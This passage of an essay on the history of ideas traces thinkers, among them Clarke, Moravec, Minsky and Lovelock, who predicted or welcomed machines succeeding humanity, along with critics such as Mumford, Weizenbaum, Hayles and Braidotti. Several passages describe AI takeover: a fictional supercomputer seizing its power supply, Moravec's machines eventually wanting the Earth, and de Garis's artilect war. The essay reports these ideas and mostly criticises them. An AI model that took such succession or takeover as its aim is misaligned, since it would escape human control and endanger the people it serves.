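The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't support the conclusion. People who know they will die can still object to anyone hastening their death, and the fact that species die out is no reason to want machines as heirs. Clarke's only support for the word "purpose" is Nietzsche, who was writing about a goal that people should set themselves. In Clarke's account, the ape-men picked up sticks to kill game and dig up roots. They led to us, but that wasn't their purpose, and humans could lead to machines in the same way. Clarke may not have held the view very firmly. He warned in the introduction that the book's chapters contradict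 one another, because he had followed each possibility as if the others did not exist.

### A privilege

On BBC television in 1964, Clarke offered the consolation without most of the argument. In a passage that O'Toole (2026) transcribes in *Quote Origin*, he called the computers of the day "complete morons" but said that machines would begin to think within another generation and eventually outthink their makers. He did not find this depressing. He said that people had superseded the Neanderthals and Cro-Magnons and presumed themselves an improvement, so they should "regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things".

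Cro-Magnons were a bad example because they belonged to the same species as Clarke's viewers. Viewers would also judge the comparison as descendants of the survivors. We are glad that our ancestors outlasted the Neanderthals because we are here, but a Neanderthal would have had no reason to be glad. By calling succession a privilege, Clarke approved of it as well as predicting it. He did not explain what would make the machines "higher", other than greater intelligence.

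### Full unemployment

Clarke's longest treatment, *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), starts from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need make, and Clarke dwelt on the word "need". He reckoned that perhaps 99 per cent of everyone who had ever lived had known nothing but necessity. Once machines met every need, people would have to decide what they were living for, and he thought that forcing that decision might be the machine's greatest virtue.

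Clarke did not think automation had yet destroyed more jobs than it had created, but he predicted that well before the end of the twenty-first century even superior people would be unable to sell their mental skills. Gardeners, handymen, fishermen and construction workers would last longest, because their work requires mobility and adaptability more than intelligence, though he expected trained apes to compete with them. He thought society would have to plan for "full unemployment" and would probably pay everyone an income from birth. He took from the science writer Nigel Calder the idea that people invented work when they invented farming and must now disinvent it.

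Clarke then asked, as unemotionally as he could, what the best human population would be in an automated world run by machines. He conceded that zero, which mathematicians would call a trivial solution, would be far from trivial to us. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had told him that there was no point in having more people than one could get to know in a lifetime, which Clarke put at between 10,000 and 100,000. After a generous allowance for wastage and special talents, he arrived at a million, at a time when the world had more than three billion people. If the machines regarded any excess as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary.

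This calculation estimates how many people a society needs, as if they were supplies. But people can have lives worth living even if nobody needs them, and strangers do not live so that others can meet them.

Clarke imagined a pleasant life for the humans who remained. Most of the land would return to wilderness, where every adolescent would spend some time, and most families would live in self-contained homes that they could move anywhere on Earth. The machines would have their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit, and the two societies would interact "continuously but lightly". People would fill their time with art, sport, science and study. Clarke correctly predicted that they would go on playing chess among themselves after machines had mastered it.

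Clarke compared these future humans to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper as farmers inside a society whose values they mostly reject. The Amish can do this because other Americans tolerate them and the law protects them, but Clarke gave no comparable reason for machines to tolerate people. He had been less comfortable about this future earlier in the essay. Good had written that fire helped to keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke replied that people might now be the other animals, "and look what's happened to them".

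### To create God

Clarke thought machines would eventually pursue goals that people could not understand, and he offered two possible endings. In one, the machines leave for the galaxy, and people reluctantly take charge of the solar system again. The other comes from a short story by Fredric Brown, in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that humans no longer control its power supply, then answers, "Now there is." Clarke called the story "an echo from the future". He wrote that our role on this planet may be "not to worship God—but to create him", after which our work would be done and it would be "time to play".

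Probably nobody outside fiction had previously come so close to saying that humanity exists to build a machine successor. But it is unclear how seriously to take the line. Clarke wrote "it may be", and his other ending doesn't involve a God. He had also made fun of people who claim to know what humans were meant for. Calder had joked that if men were intended to work the soil they would have longer arms. Clarke's favourite example was an old lady who opposed space exploration because people should stay at home and watch television, "as God meant us to". Yet he then said it was time to play this game "in earnest, while we still have some control over the rules". People who control the rules are choosing their own purpose, so the closing lines make most sense as a suggestion about what humanity might choose.

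Clarke's lines do not work as a report of a purpose that humanity already has, because a God who does not exist until people build him cannot have given them the job of building him, and Clarke named nobody else who could have. Teilhard avoided this problem by insisting that Omega already existed. The story is also less reassuring than the lines that follow it. Its machine secures its power supply before it answers a question, which shows that it is cunning but gives people no reason to worship it.

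Clarke's 1968 essay differs from his 1962 one in promising that people will play. In the earlier essay, people had served their purpose once the machines no longer needed them, and Clarke saw nothing to regret if they disappeared. In the later one, creating God is the last job in a world of full unemployment, and people live on in retirement after they have done it.

Clarke was inconsistent about who the stepping stones were. In his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, published in the same year, aliens move first their brains and then their thoughts into machines. A passage in Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* describes biologists who speculate that the robot body might itself be "no more than a stepping-stone" to spirit. There the successors are the original beings, transformed, and machines are only a stage. According to the publisher's account of Westfahl's *Arthur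 C. Clarke* (2018), Clarke was not inclined to mysticism but needed mystical language to describe such advanced beings. He may have written about God in the essay for the same reason. In a talk about life in 2001, given around 1970, Clarke again forecast full unemployment, hoped for a much smaller population, and said ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by that year. He left God out and ended with the need for better education.

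### Older minds elsewhere

Scientists who wrote about alien life presented machine succession as something that might happen on any inhabited planet. In *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway asserted that a general-purpose computer can think in every sense of the word, provided that thinking is explicitly defined. Clarke quoted this and called the proviso "the joker". In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Dick (2003) quotes MacGowan and Ordway's forecast that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled". In their view, it could prevent this only by keeping the machines stupid and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories.

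The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and his American colleague Carl Sagan were gentler in *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, published the same year. They considered artificial intelligence among galactic civilisations in their last chapter. They pointed out that radio messages take so long to travel between stars that conversation would frustrate beings who live for decades but be much more interesting to beings with very long lives. Dick thinks readers overlooked the idea because the other chapters assumed that aliens would be biological.

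Dick took this reasoning further. Intelligent life could have arisen billions of years ago, and he thought a civilisation with computers would probably remain biological for no more than a few thousand years. He concluded that if civilisations last for a billion years, only about one in a million is still biological. He assumed that societies always improve intelligence when they can, and that they survive for a very long time after they stop being biological. Both assumptions may be wrong. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) listed reasons why some aliens might never develop advanced machines, including taboos, a shortage of minerals, and bodies so adaptable that they don't need machines.

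The SETI Institute, which searches for signs of alien intelligence, has since stated the forecast for our own planet: "We are engineering our successors." Even if every civilisation did the same, this would show only what usually happens to civilisations, not what their purpose is. MacGowan and Ordway, at least, described succession as something a society must resign itself to.

### Bees and redesigned bodies

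In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan called man the sex organs of the machine world, helping machines multiply and take new forms as bees do for plants. In return, the machines give people wealth. Butler had already compared people to the bees that pollinate clover, and McLuhan's comparison gives people no more duty to the machines than Butler's did.

McLuhan also believed, like Butler in "Lucubratio Ebria", that technologies are extensions of the human body. He liked Clarke's idea that people might temporarily join with machines and "become a spaceship or a submarine or a TV network". McLuhan (1965) quoted it in *Alarums in a Brave New World*, a review of a book about cyborgs, and suggested that science fiction, pushed far enough, could become "humanistic philosophy".

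The Polish writer Stanisław Lem compared technological and biological evolution at length in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He considered machines that would amplify intelligence, and he criticised the human body as a piece of engineering, much as Clarke had criticised the eye. Lem used the body's defects to ask how people might redesign themselves, whereas Clarke took them as a reason to expect machines to replace people. Lem did not treat either course as humanity's destiny.

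### Mumford's electronic God

Mumford attacked this way of thinking in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. His main concept was the "megamachine", which CounterPunch's *Homo Technomorphis* (2014) describes as centralised power that uses technical means to regiment huge populations, as in ancient Egypt or Nazi Germany. He thought computers were giving it a new form. In a passage quoted in McLuhan's New Sciences' *Mumford on McLuhan*, he predicted that man's final achievement would be "to create an ineffable electronic God", and that the people who controlled the new megamachine would be its last victims, because it would absorb and so eliminate human intelligence.

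Mumford named McLuhan as the prophet and may not have had Clarke in mind, although his words sound like a horrified reply to what Clarke had written two years earlier. He accused McLuhan of demanding "unconditional surrender" to technology and of denying that tools began as servants of human purposes. McLuhan had written that electric technology would turn the entire business of man into learning and knowing. Mumford called this "a pathetically academic picture of the potentialities of man".

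That objection also applies to Clarke, and to Bernal before him, since both ranked beings mainly by their intelligence. If affection, skill and bodily pleasure matter too, a machine that is more intelligent than a person is not necessarily better in other ways.

Clarke and Mumford had already disagreed about space travel. Arsov notes that Clarke called Mumford's view of space "slightly myopic" in the 1962 edition of *Profiles of the Future*. Clarke's 1968 essay also contains a partial answer to the charge of regimentation. In it, machines abolish the drudgery on which every megamachine has depended, and people become nomads in a wilderness, a life very different from the regimented labor of building pyramids.

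But Clarke did not explain how society would reach that point. Somebody would own the machines while everyone else lost their jobs, and somebody would have to decide who could have children while the population fell from billions to a million. Those people would have the kind of power that worried Mumford. Clarke left the practical details of the new economy to others and hoped that politics and economics would one day seem as trivial as the theological debates of the Middle Ages.

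### Parents and midwives

James Lovelock, the English scientist who proposed that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate, revived the idea in *Novacene* (2019), published when he was ninety-nine. He expected electronic beings to think thousands of times faster than people and to see us much as we see plants. He called them cyborgs, although they would be entirely electronic. Like Huxley, he believed the universe had begun to understand itself through humans. He expected the cyborgs to continue this work, and saw humans as their parents and midwives.

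Lovelock had a more definite reason than Clarke to expect peace. He argued that electronic beings would also need a cool planet, and that these cyborgs would want to preserve living things because they help to keep the Earth cool. But plants, algae and microbes do most of this cooling, so his argument gives the cyborgs a reason to protect forests and plankton but hardly any reason to keep people.

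## Why did Hans Moravec and other roboticists call intelligent machines our children?

They thought the most important thing people pass on is information, and that machines could inherit it. Hans Moravec, who spent most of his career building robots at Carnegie Mellon University, held this view ten years before he published the book that made him known for it. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, written while he was still at Stanford, Moravec (1978) predicted that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe". He thought this might be less bad than it sounds. People die anyway, he argued, and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see the culture become as robust as possible.

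Moravec admitted that any sane person might want to delay such machines, and gave two reasons not to. If the United States stopped developing technology, it would succumb to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. This repeats Butler's argument about rival mill owners, and it explains why people would find it hard to stop, but not why they should welcome the result. If the whole human race stopped, a virus, an asteroid or some other accident would eventually kill everybody. That is a good reason to want a capable civilisation, but not to want one in which machines have replaced people.

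### A takeover from the genes

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec fitted this forecast into a theory of evolution. He borrowed the main idea from Graham Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist who had suggested in 1982 that life began in clay. Clay crystals contain irregularities, which a growing crystal repeats layer after layer. On this hypothesis, some clays happened to help carbon-based molecules form, and survived better because of them. Eventually those molecules could copy themselves without the clay and replaced it, which Cairns-Smith called a genetic takeover. According to *Memetic Takeover*, a web essay on cultural evolution, Moravec was the first to propose that human culture would bring about another.

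Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, traced how culture came to change faster than genes. Genetic evolution can test a new idea only by producing a new body. An animal that learns can try several ideas in one lifetime, and animals that teach each other can keep the results. Foresight lets them reject a bad idea before it hurts anyone. Engineers now rediscover in years what biological evolution took millions of years to produce.

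Much of what makes us human is therefore no longer in our genes but in nervous systems, libraries and computers. For now, this culture needs people to look after it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass it on to new generations of machines. Then "our DNA will find itself out of a job", in the words of the book, as reproduced on organism.earth.

Cairns-Smith's theory is an awkward model for machines inheriting human culture. The carbon-based molecules could take over from the clay by copying themselves better, without preserving its patterns. If machines take over from people in the same way, they might keep human culture or drop whatever does not help them multiply, so Moravec needed a separate argument that they would keep it.

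On the last page of *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that evolution had, perhaps by accident, put people in a position to choose their own goals, and that he was arguing for one such goal. He predicted succession, approved of it, and recommended it as a purpose, but he did not claim that evolution intended it or that anyone had assigned it.

### Counting the brain's operations

To estimate when machines would be ready, Moravec compared computer vision with the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting about ten results a second on its patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. A program needed at least 100 instructions to compute one such result:

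1,000,000 fibres × 10 results a second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume. Moravec scaled up from the retina by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion (10^13) instructions a second, or a million times the power of a desktop computer of the late 1980s. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate a millionfold gain would take forty years, so he expected a personal computer to match the brain at the end of the 2020s. He expected a supercomputer to do so in a little over twenty years.

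Ten years later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an extract from his next book, Moravec (1998) scaled up by volume alone and arrived at 100 trillion (10^14). At his rate of progress, computers become ten times cheaper in less than seven years, so even a large error in the estimate moves the date only a little. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that costs had also begun to fall faster, which left the date for a $1,000 computer at about 2030. His earlier forecasts had been worse; in 1974 he had thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could do the job in about ten years. In the finished book, *Robot*, Moravec (1999) put human-level machines at 2040 and superior ones at 2050.

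In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026) called the hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". Moravec also expected factories to train robots' programs on much larger computers and then copy the results into each machine, which is close to how companies now produce AI systems. But he was wrong about the route. He thought robots that see and move would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, and that reasoning would be easy to add later. Instead, language models learned to reason and write well while robots remained clumsy. Cheap computers are also not evidence that the retina is a fair sample of the brain, or that people should welcome what runs on the machines.

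### The pension

Moravec envisioned a pension for humans, the parents of these machines. "We will retire the entire human race", he said in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He explained that the state would tax robot-run industries and use the money to lower the retirement age step by step until it reached birth.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described how humans living on pensions might keep control. Only humans would vote. Companies would have something like all of corporate law built into their motives, so they would not want to cheat, and honest companies would join forces against any that malfunctioned. He expected "few qualms" about denying rights even to very superior machines, because engineers could design them to enjoy serving. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to give up the pension, the vote and legal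 standing as a human, and leave the Earth with a severance payment.

This arrangement would hold for as long as somebody enforced it. But Moravec expected companies to move research into space, where some of their divisions would outlive the parent firms and begin to redesign themselves. They would compete with one another and with the former humans, and those that fell behind would probably be eaten. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, he told Platt that these machines would eventually want the Earth too. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". Humans would therefore have a comfortable retirement only for a time, whereas Clarke imagined that they could play indefinitely.

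### A mind moved layer by layer

Moravec looked for a way to join the machines because he did not want to spend eternity listening to them explain their discoveries to him in baby talk. In *After Life*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. The robot scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The patient can press a button to switch between the brain tissue and the simulation, as often as necessary to check that nothing feels different. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the abandoned body dies and the patient wakes in a new one, in a colour and material of his or her choice. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles later made this scene the starting point of her criticism of such hopes.

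The patient can't quite use the button to verify survival, though it seems to offer a way. If the simulation reproduces every signal, it also reproduces the patient's report, so the patient will say that nothing has changed whether or not anything has.

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, therefore relied on a theory of what a person is. He rejected "body identity", which ties people to the matter they are made of, in favour of "pattern identity", which defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body. If the process survives, so does the person, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many books print it. Two copies of a person are the same person at first, but they diverge as they have different experiences. He thought that destroying one copy immediately would lose almost nothing, but that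 doing so after a year of separate life would be murder.

Critics have objected that this treats the mind as a soul that can leave the body. One writer quoted in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, found dualism built into Moravec's language. Given his title, Moravec probably would not have denied it. A bigger problem for his theory is that if a person is a pattern, the changes that follow the operation could replace the person. Uploaded people would speed up their thinking, postpone boredom, and exchange memories with others until they remembered mostly other people's lives. In a 1993 passage quoted in Filiss's *Uploading*, Moravec wrote that a mind that kept replacing its parts with better ones would end up much like the AIs, and "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

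Uploading therefore begins as a transformation but may end as a replacement, and nobody could say when one became the other. Moravec was content to leave the matter open, saying in his 1994 talk that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. But the two outcomes are not equivalent under his idea of pattern identity. A robot that has learned from people contains some of their knowledge but not the pattern of any particular person, so by that standard nobody survives in it.

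### Inheritance and gratitude

Others had made similar claims before *Mind Children*. The astronomer Robert Jastrow, who founded a NASA research institute, argued in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) that human evolution was nearly over and that the next intelligent species would probably be silicon. He also imagined a scientist transferring his mind to a computer and living on there, which would make the new species partly a continuation of the old one. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, ranked the appearance of artificial intelligence with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. He expected intelligent machines to have no more wish to dominate people than people have to take nuts from squirrels. But machines could harm people without wanting to dominate them, just as people harm squirrels by cutting down their trees. Fredkin's ranking also doesn't show that artificial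 intelligence would be good, since a disaster could be just as significant.

Marvin Minsky adopted Moravec's phrase. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) proposed to extend human life by replacing worn-out parts, eventually including every part of the brain. People would then be turning themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He thought the contents of a mind would take up little room. Memory experiments suggested that people retain at most about two bits a second, which at twelve hours a day for a hundred years comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. But those experiments tested memory for things like pictures and nonsense syllables. Minsky conceded that he had no good estimate for skills such as painting or skiing and was only guessing that the figure would be similar.

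Marvin Minsky answered the title question of his 1994 essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" with yes, "but they will be our children". He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste". This is close to a claim about humanity's purpose. But like Winwood Reade's argument from gratitude, it gives no reason to want a new kind of being, since a lasting human civilisation would also keep that work from going to waste.

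### What the children would inherit

Moravec meant the comparison with children seriously. When Platt suggested that his machines would bring about our demise, Moravec replied that they would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison is persuasive for the passing on of knowledge, because adopted children and pupils carry on much of what they learn from people unrelated to them, and there is no obvious reason why a machine could not do the same.

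In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values", and in a 1994 talk he gave two reasons for thinking so. Machines would be cautious about altering principles that had worked for a long time, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of changing their own character. They would also benefit from a reputation for decency, because they would live among beings who never die or forget. Both arguments have some force, but the second protects only those with something to offer in exchange, and pensioners who produce nothing have little. Moravec also said in the talk that these principles would evolve by natural selection, so the values that lasted would be the ones that helped machines to survive.

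Human parents don't have to design their children's values from nothing. They build on the hunger, fear and desire for company that come with a child's body. *The Technium*, the writer Kevin Kelly's website, praises Moravec's formulation because it raises the question of how to bring up such children. *The Technium* also questions whether the machines would replace us, arguing that new species usually find new niches instead of driving out the occupants of old ones. Moravec had described intelligent machines as rivals for the niche people already occupy, which seems the better description if they can do every human job more cheaply.

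Moravec's own plans fit the comparison badly. He proposed building machines to enjoy servitude, denying them the vote and editing their minds if they misbehaved, which parents do not usually do to their children. Treating the machines this way to fund human pensions would be outrageous if they really were our children, but if they are only equipment, nobody has a parent's reason to be proud when they take over.

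Parents also decide only for their own family, whereas the builders of these machines would be deciding for everyone. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this future, Moravec answered, "They'll get used to it!" He added that nobody would be forced into anything, because in a market people would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to understand them. But people who buy such robots have not agreed to the end of the human species, and Moravec had just told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", as evolution is.

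### Weizenbaum and Rubin

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He defended the comparison in an interview with Pörksen from about 1998, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He was worried about the idea that a human being is nothing but an information-processing machine. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin, which made murdering them seem acceptable, and he thought talk of "meat machines" could likewise make the end of humanity seem bearable. He believed Moravec shared with Nazism the degradation of actual people and the dream of a perfect new man. He did not think people needed to fear the robots Moravec predicted, and he refused to argue about whether engineers could build them. He also suspected male researchers of "uterine envy".

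The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who valued minds enough to want backups of every one and thought that killing a year-old copy of a person was murder. He also proposed to make everybody rich. As for envy, he told Platt that he had been devoted to robots since early childhood. But Weizenbaum was right that the vocabulary makes some questions harder to ask, because someone who calls the body "jelly" has already decided that losing it would not matter.

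In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin argued more calmly that the machines would differ from us more than we differ from our lemur-like ancestors, who could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified by ours. He concluded that we cannot judge whether the machines' world would be better. He thought we cannot assume they would be kind, since love and curiosity belong to our biological nature, and if they outcompeted us, "prey" might describe us better than "parent". He added that the theory of evolution does not require a species to commit suicide.

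Moravec had answered such doubts in 1995. He argued that the machines would develop from our first programs and so keep many of our priorities, and that they would take an interest in us as their past. He thought they might even reconstruct everyone who had ever lived, in simulations accurate to the atom. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci interprets such hopes as a form of apocalyptic faith. Rubin replies that people are fascinated by the dodo and keep its bones in museums. This is a better argument than his lemur example, because it applies even if the machines do stay curious about us. Still, Rubin went too far in treating everything about the machines as unknowable. Engineers who write the first programs can influence what comes later, even if they cannot guarantee it.

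### Prediction without welcome, and war

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, accepted much of Moravec's forecast but disliked it, and he did not welcome the machines as children. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans, and he pictured a world in 2050 dominated by machines. Like Turing's forecast, this assumes that more intelligent machines would want control and be able to get it. Warwick soon began to argue that people should become part machine to keep up, and he had surgeons implant electronics in his arm.

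Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, thought people would never agree on whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divided people into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who think the risk to humanity is too great. He argued that the Terrans would have to attack first, knowing they could not win once the machines existed, and that the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. He predicted a war late in this century that would kill billions.

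De Garis assumed that neither side would compromise and that the Terrans would recognise the last safe moment when it came. Both assumptions are doubtful, but he at least took the opponents seriously, whereas Moravec had expected them to get used to the idea. De Garis said he was a Cosmist himself because he thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if intelligence stopped at the human level. He continued his research while warning the public that it might lead to the worst war in history.

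## What did posthumanist thinkers accept and reject in the idea?

Most posthumanist thinkers accepted that humans have no fixed nature and no guaranteed place at the top, but rejected the conclusion that machines should take that place. Hans Moravec thought of posthumans as something engineers would build, whereas many scholars in the humanities thought people became posthuman when they stopped believing a particular picture of themselves. The philosophers David Roden and Nick Land were exceptions. Roden wrote about future beings that might really exist, and Land looked forward to the end of humanity.

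### An idea that may end

The literary critic Ihab Hassan brought the word "posthumanism" into cultural criticism with "Prometheus as Performer: Toward a Posthumanist Culture?", published in The Georgia Review in 1977. Tabbi (2024) writes in *Mary Shelley’s Modern and Shelley Jackson’s Postmodern Prometheus* that most scholars credit Hassan with coining the word, and finds him deeply conflicted about what posthumanism promised. Hassan wrote that "five hundred years of humanism may be coming to an end". The humanism he had in mind was the European view, held since the Renaissance, of man as a self-contained, rational being and the measure of everything else.

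Hassan was following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had argued in *The Order of Things* (1966) that "man" was a recent invention of the human sciences and might vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Hassan insisted that this did not mean the literal end of man. An idea of humanity could end without harming human beings, just as astronomers ended the idea that the Earth is at the centre of the universe without harming the Earth. Hassan also asked whether artificial intelligence would supersede the human brain or only extend its powers, and answered that nobody knew. He was surer that computers were already changing what people thought a human being was.

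Donna Haraway, a historian of science, went further in her "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985). A cyborg is a mixture of organism and machine, and she argued that people in rich societies were cyborgs already. Biologists had blurred the line between humans and animals, and computers had blurred the line between living things and machines. Haraway, a socialist feminist, welcomed the blurring because those lines had helped to justify treating some people as closer to nature and so fit to be ruled. She knew that cyborgs came out of military research and industry, but thought they might not serve the purposes of the institutions that produced them.

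Donna Haraway's cyborg has no paradise to return to and no destiny to fulfil. She also described another version, the final goal of the West's long effort to produce a self that depends on nobody, "a man in space". She called that goal awful. It is close to what J. D. Bernal and Moravec had hoped for. In a 2006 interview, she said she had stopped using the word "posthuman" because enthusiasts for enhancement had come to use it for the next stage of evolution.

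Haraway's argument shows that mixing with machines need not lead to any particular outcome, but it doesn't rule out that humans will be replaced. Someone with a pacemaker is a cyborg in her sense, and so is someone who has just lost a job to a machine.

### How information lost its body

N. Katherine Hayles gave the fullest reply to Moravec in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). After reading his account of the robot surgeon, she wondered how anyone so intelligent could believe that a mind would be unchanged by the operation, and she concluded that the belief had a history.

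It began, in her account, with a useful piece of engineering. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is. If a message has probability *p*, it carries −log₂ *p* bits. A message picked from two equally likely ones therefore carries one bit, and a message picked from eight carries three:

−log₂(1/8) = 3

Shannon's measure gives the same result whether the message travels as ink or as electrical pulses, and whether it names the winner of a horse race or announces a death. Shannon left meaning out deliberately, because a telephone engineer has to transmit every message equally well. The British physicist Donald MacKay instead defined the information in a message as the change it makes in the person who receives it. His definition tied information to particular listeners and their circumstances, but the change was hard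 to measure. Hayles argued that Shannon's definition won largely because engineers could calculate with it.

People then forgot what the definition had left out. They began to treat information as something that could pass unaltered from one body to another, and bodies as containers for it. In 1950 Norbert Wiener suggested that it was possible in principle to telegraph a human being. Moravec's claim that a person is a pattern, and the rest "mere jelly", came later from the same habit. Hayles also compared his operation with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. Turing had hidden the bodies so that only the words would count, and Moravec went on to assume that the body had never mattered.

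Hayles's most original point is that the patient in Moravec's uploading scenario is the self-owning individual of earlier political philosophy. Since the seventeenth century, political philosophers had described the individual as someone who owns himself and has a body much as he has a house. Moravec's patient chooses the operation, checks the robot surgeon's work with a button, and then leaves his body. Moravec presented uploading as a radical break with the human past, but Hayles concluded that he had only offered this older idea of the self immortality. In her view, only the small part of humanity with enough wealth and leisure to think of themselves as independent had ever been able to live this way.

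Hayles did not want to restore the older picture. She borrowed an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who had studied how sailors steer a large ship into harbour. Several people take bearings, pass on numbers and draw lines on a chart, and none of them works out the ship's position alone. Hayles argued that this kind of thinking has always involved tools and other people, so people can be part of a thinking system that includes computers without losing anything they had before. She feared a culture whose members regard their bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being". She hoped for posthumans who would use information technology while accepting that they live in bodies, depend on a complicated material world, and die.

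Moravec can answer part of this objection, because he gave his patient a new body and never thought that a pattern could exist without something to run on. Information always needs a medium, but that doesn't show that a mind needs flesh. Hayles also had a stronger argument, that evolution has shaped human thought around a particular kind of body, so a mind in a very different body would think differently. A thorough enough surgeon could try to simulate the hormones and the gut too. But a patient who kept all that would gain much less from the operation, and Moravec conceded that uploaded people who kept improving themselves would stop being human. Hayles was therefore right about the eventual result, even if the patient notices no change at first.

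Her case for mortality is weaker. Expecting death and planning for it is sensible, and people who imagine that they can leave their bodies may well take worse care of the planet. But neither point is a reason to refuse extra years if a doctor can provide them. A woman of eighty can want those years to see her grandchildren grow up, without any fantasy of unlimited power.

### Refusing the ladder

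Cary Wolfe, an American literary theorist who writes about animals, called transhumanism an intensification of humanism in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010). He thought transhumanists had kept its worst part. Humanists had said that people become fully human by rising above the animal and the body, and had ranked other species low because they lack language and reason. By that ranking, a being that reasoned better than humans would rank above them, which Moravec cheerfully accepted. Wolfe rejected the ranking, so he saw a faster reasoner as a different kind of creature but not a superior one.

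The philosopher Rosi Braidotti reached a similar position in *The Posthuman* (2013). She argued that "Man" had never represented everybody, since the model was usually European, male and able-bodied. She proposed valuing the life that runs through all species. She called this *zoe*, the Greek word for bare living as opposed to the life of a citizen. Her posthuman subject is tied to other people, animals and machines, and does not rank above them.

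Refusing to rank kinds of beings takes away the usual reason for calling machines our rightful heirs. Clarke had promised that people would be stepping stones to "higher things", but without a ranking nothing is higher. It also means Wolfe and Braidotti can't object to replacement on the ground that humans deserve to keep the top place. They need a more ordinary reason, such as that billions of people are alive and want to stay alive. That reason is strong enough, and it would also protect many animals.

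Some critics on the left think people need the humanism that posthumanists have given up. *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*, an article in the journal Historical Materialism, describes posthumanism as antihumanist and calls for antifascists to return to the humanism of the "Internationale", the socialist anthem, which promises to unite the human race. People are easier to rally against a threat to humanity if they believe they belong to it. Braidotti complained that earlier appeals to a shared humanity had left out most of the people concerned, but that is a reason to widen the appeal, not necessarily to drop it.

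### After the Sun

Jean-François Lyotard, the French philosopher who made "postmodern" a familiar word, had spoken at the same conference as Hassan. His "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", the first chapter of *The Inhuman* (1988), is a dialogue between two voices, "He" and "She". One sets out the best-known argument for thought without a body, and the other criticizes it in detail.

He begins with the death of the Sun, which he puts about 4.5 billion years away. When a person dies, others remain to remember and to argue about what the death meant. Nobody will remain after the Sun dies, so philosophers' endless questions will stop. He therefore thinks the only serious problem left is how thought can continue once life on Earth is impossible. *Can Desire Go On Without A Body?*, an essay in the journal Culture Machine, explains that he compares the body to hardware and thought to software.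 The software depends on hardware that the Sun will destroy, so engineers have to find something else for it to run on. He believes much present-day scientific research already serves this goal, whether or not the scientists know it.

He then raises the difficulty that computers of the 1980s followed explicit rules, while people often think by seeing a situation as a whole and noticing resemblances, much as the eye takes in a scene with blurred edges. He suspects that this way of thinking comes from having a body, and he sees little value in saving a machine that only calculates.

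She accepts that technology continues a growth of complexity that began long before humans, and that humans carry this process without being its source. But she thinks that real thinking is painful. A writer or painter who wants something new has to set aside what comes easily and wait, without knowing what will arrive. Most people prefer what they have already thought, because it is comfortable. So she asks whether the thinking machines will suffer. If they won't, she sees no reason for them to do anything except rearrange what is already in their memories.

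Her second reservation is about gender. In her view, each sex lacks something that it can neither supply for itself nor get from the other, and this lack produces the desire that sets thought going. She says the machines will have to carry this unsettled difference into space along with their energy supply, though she is not asking for male and female robots.

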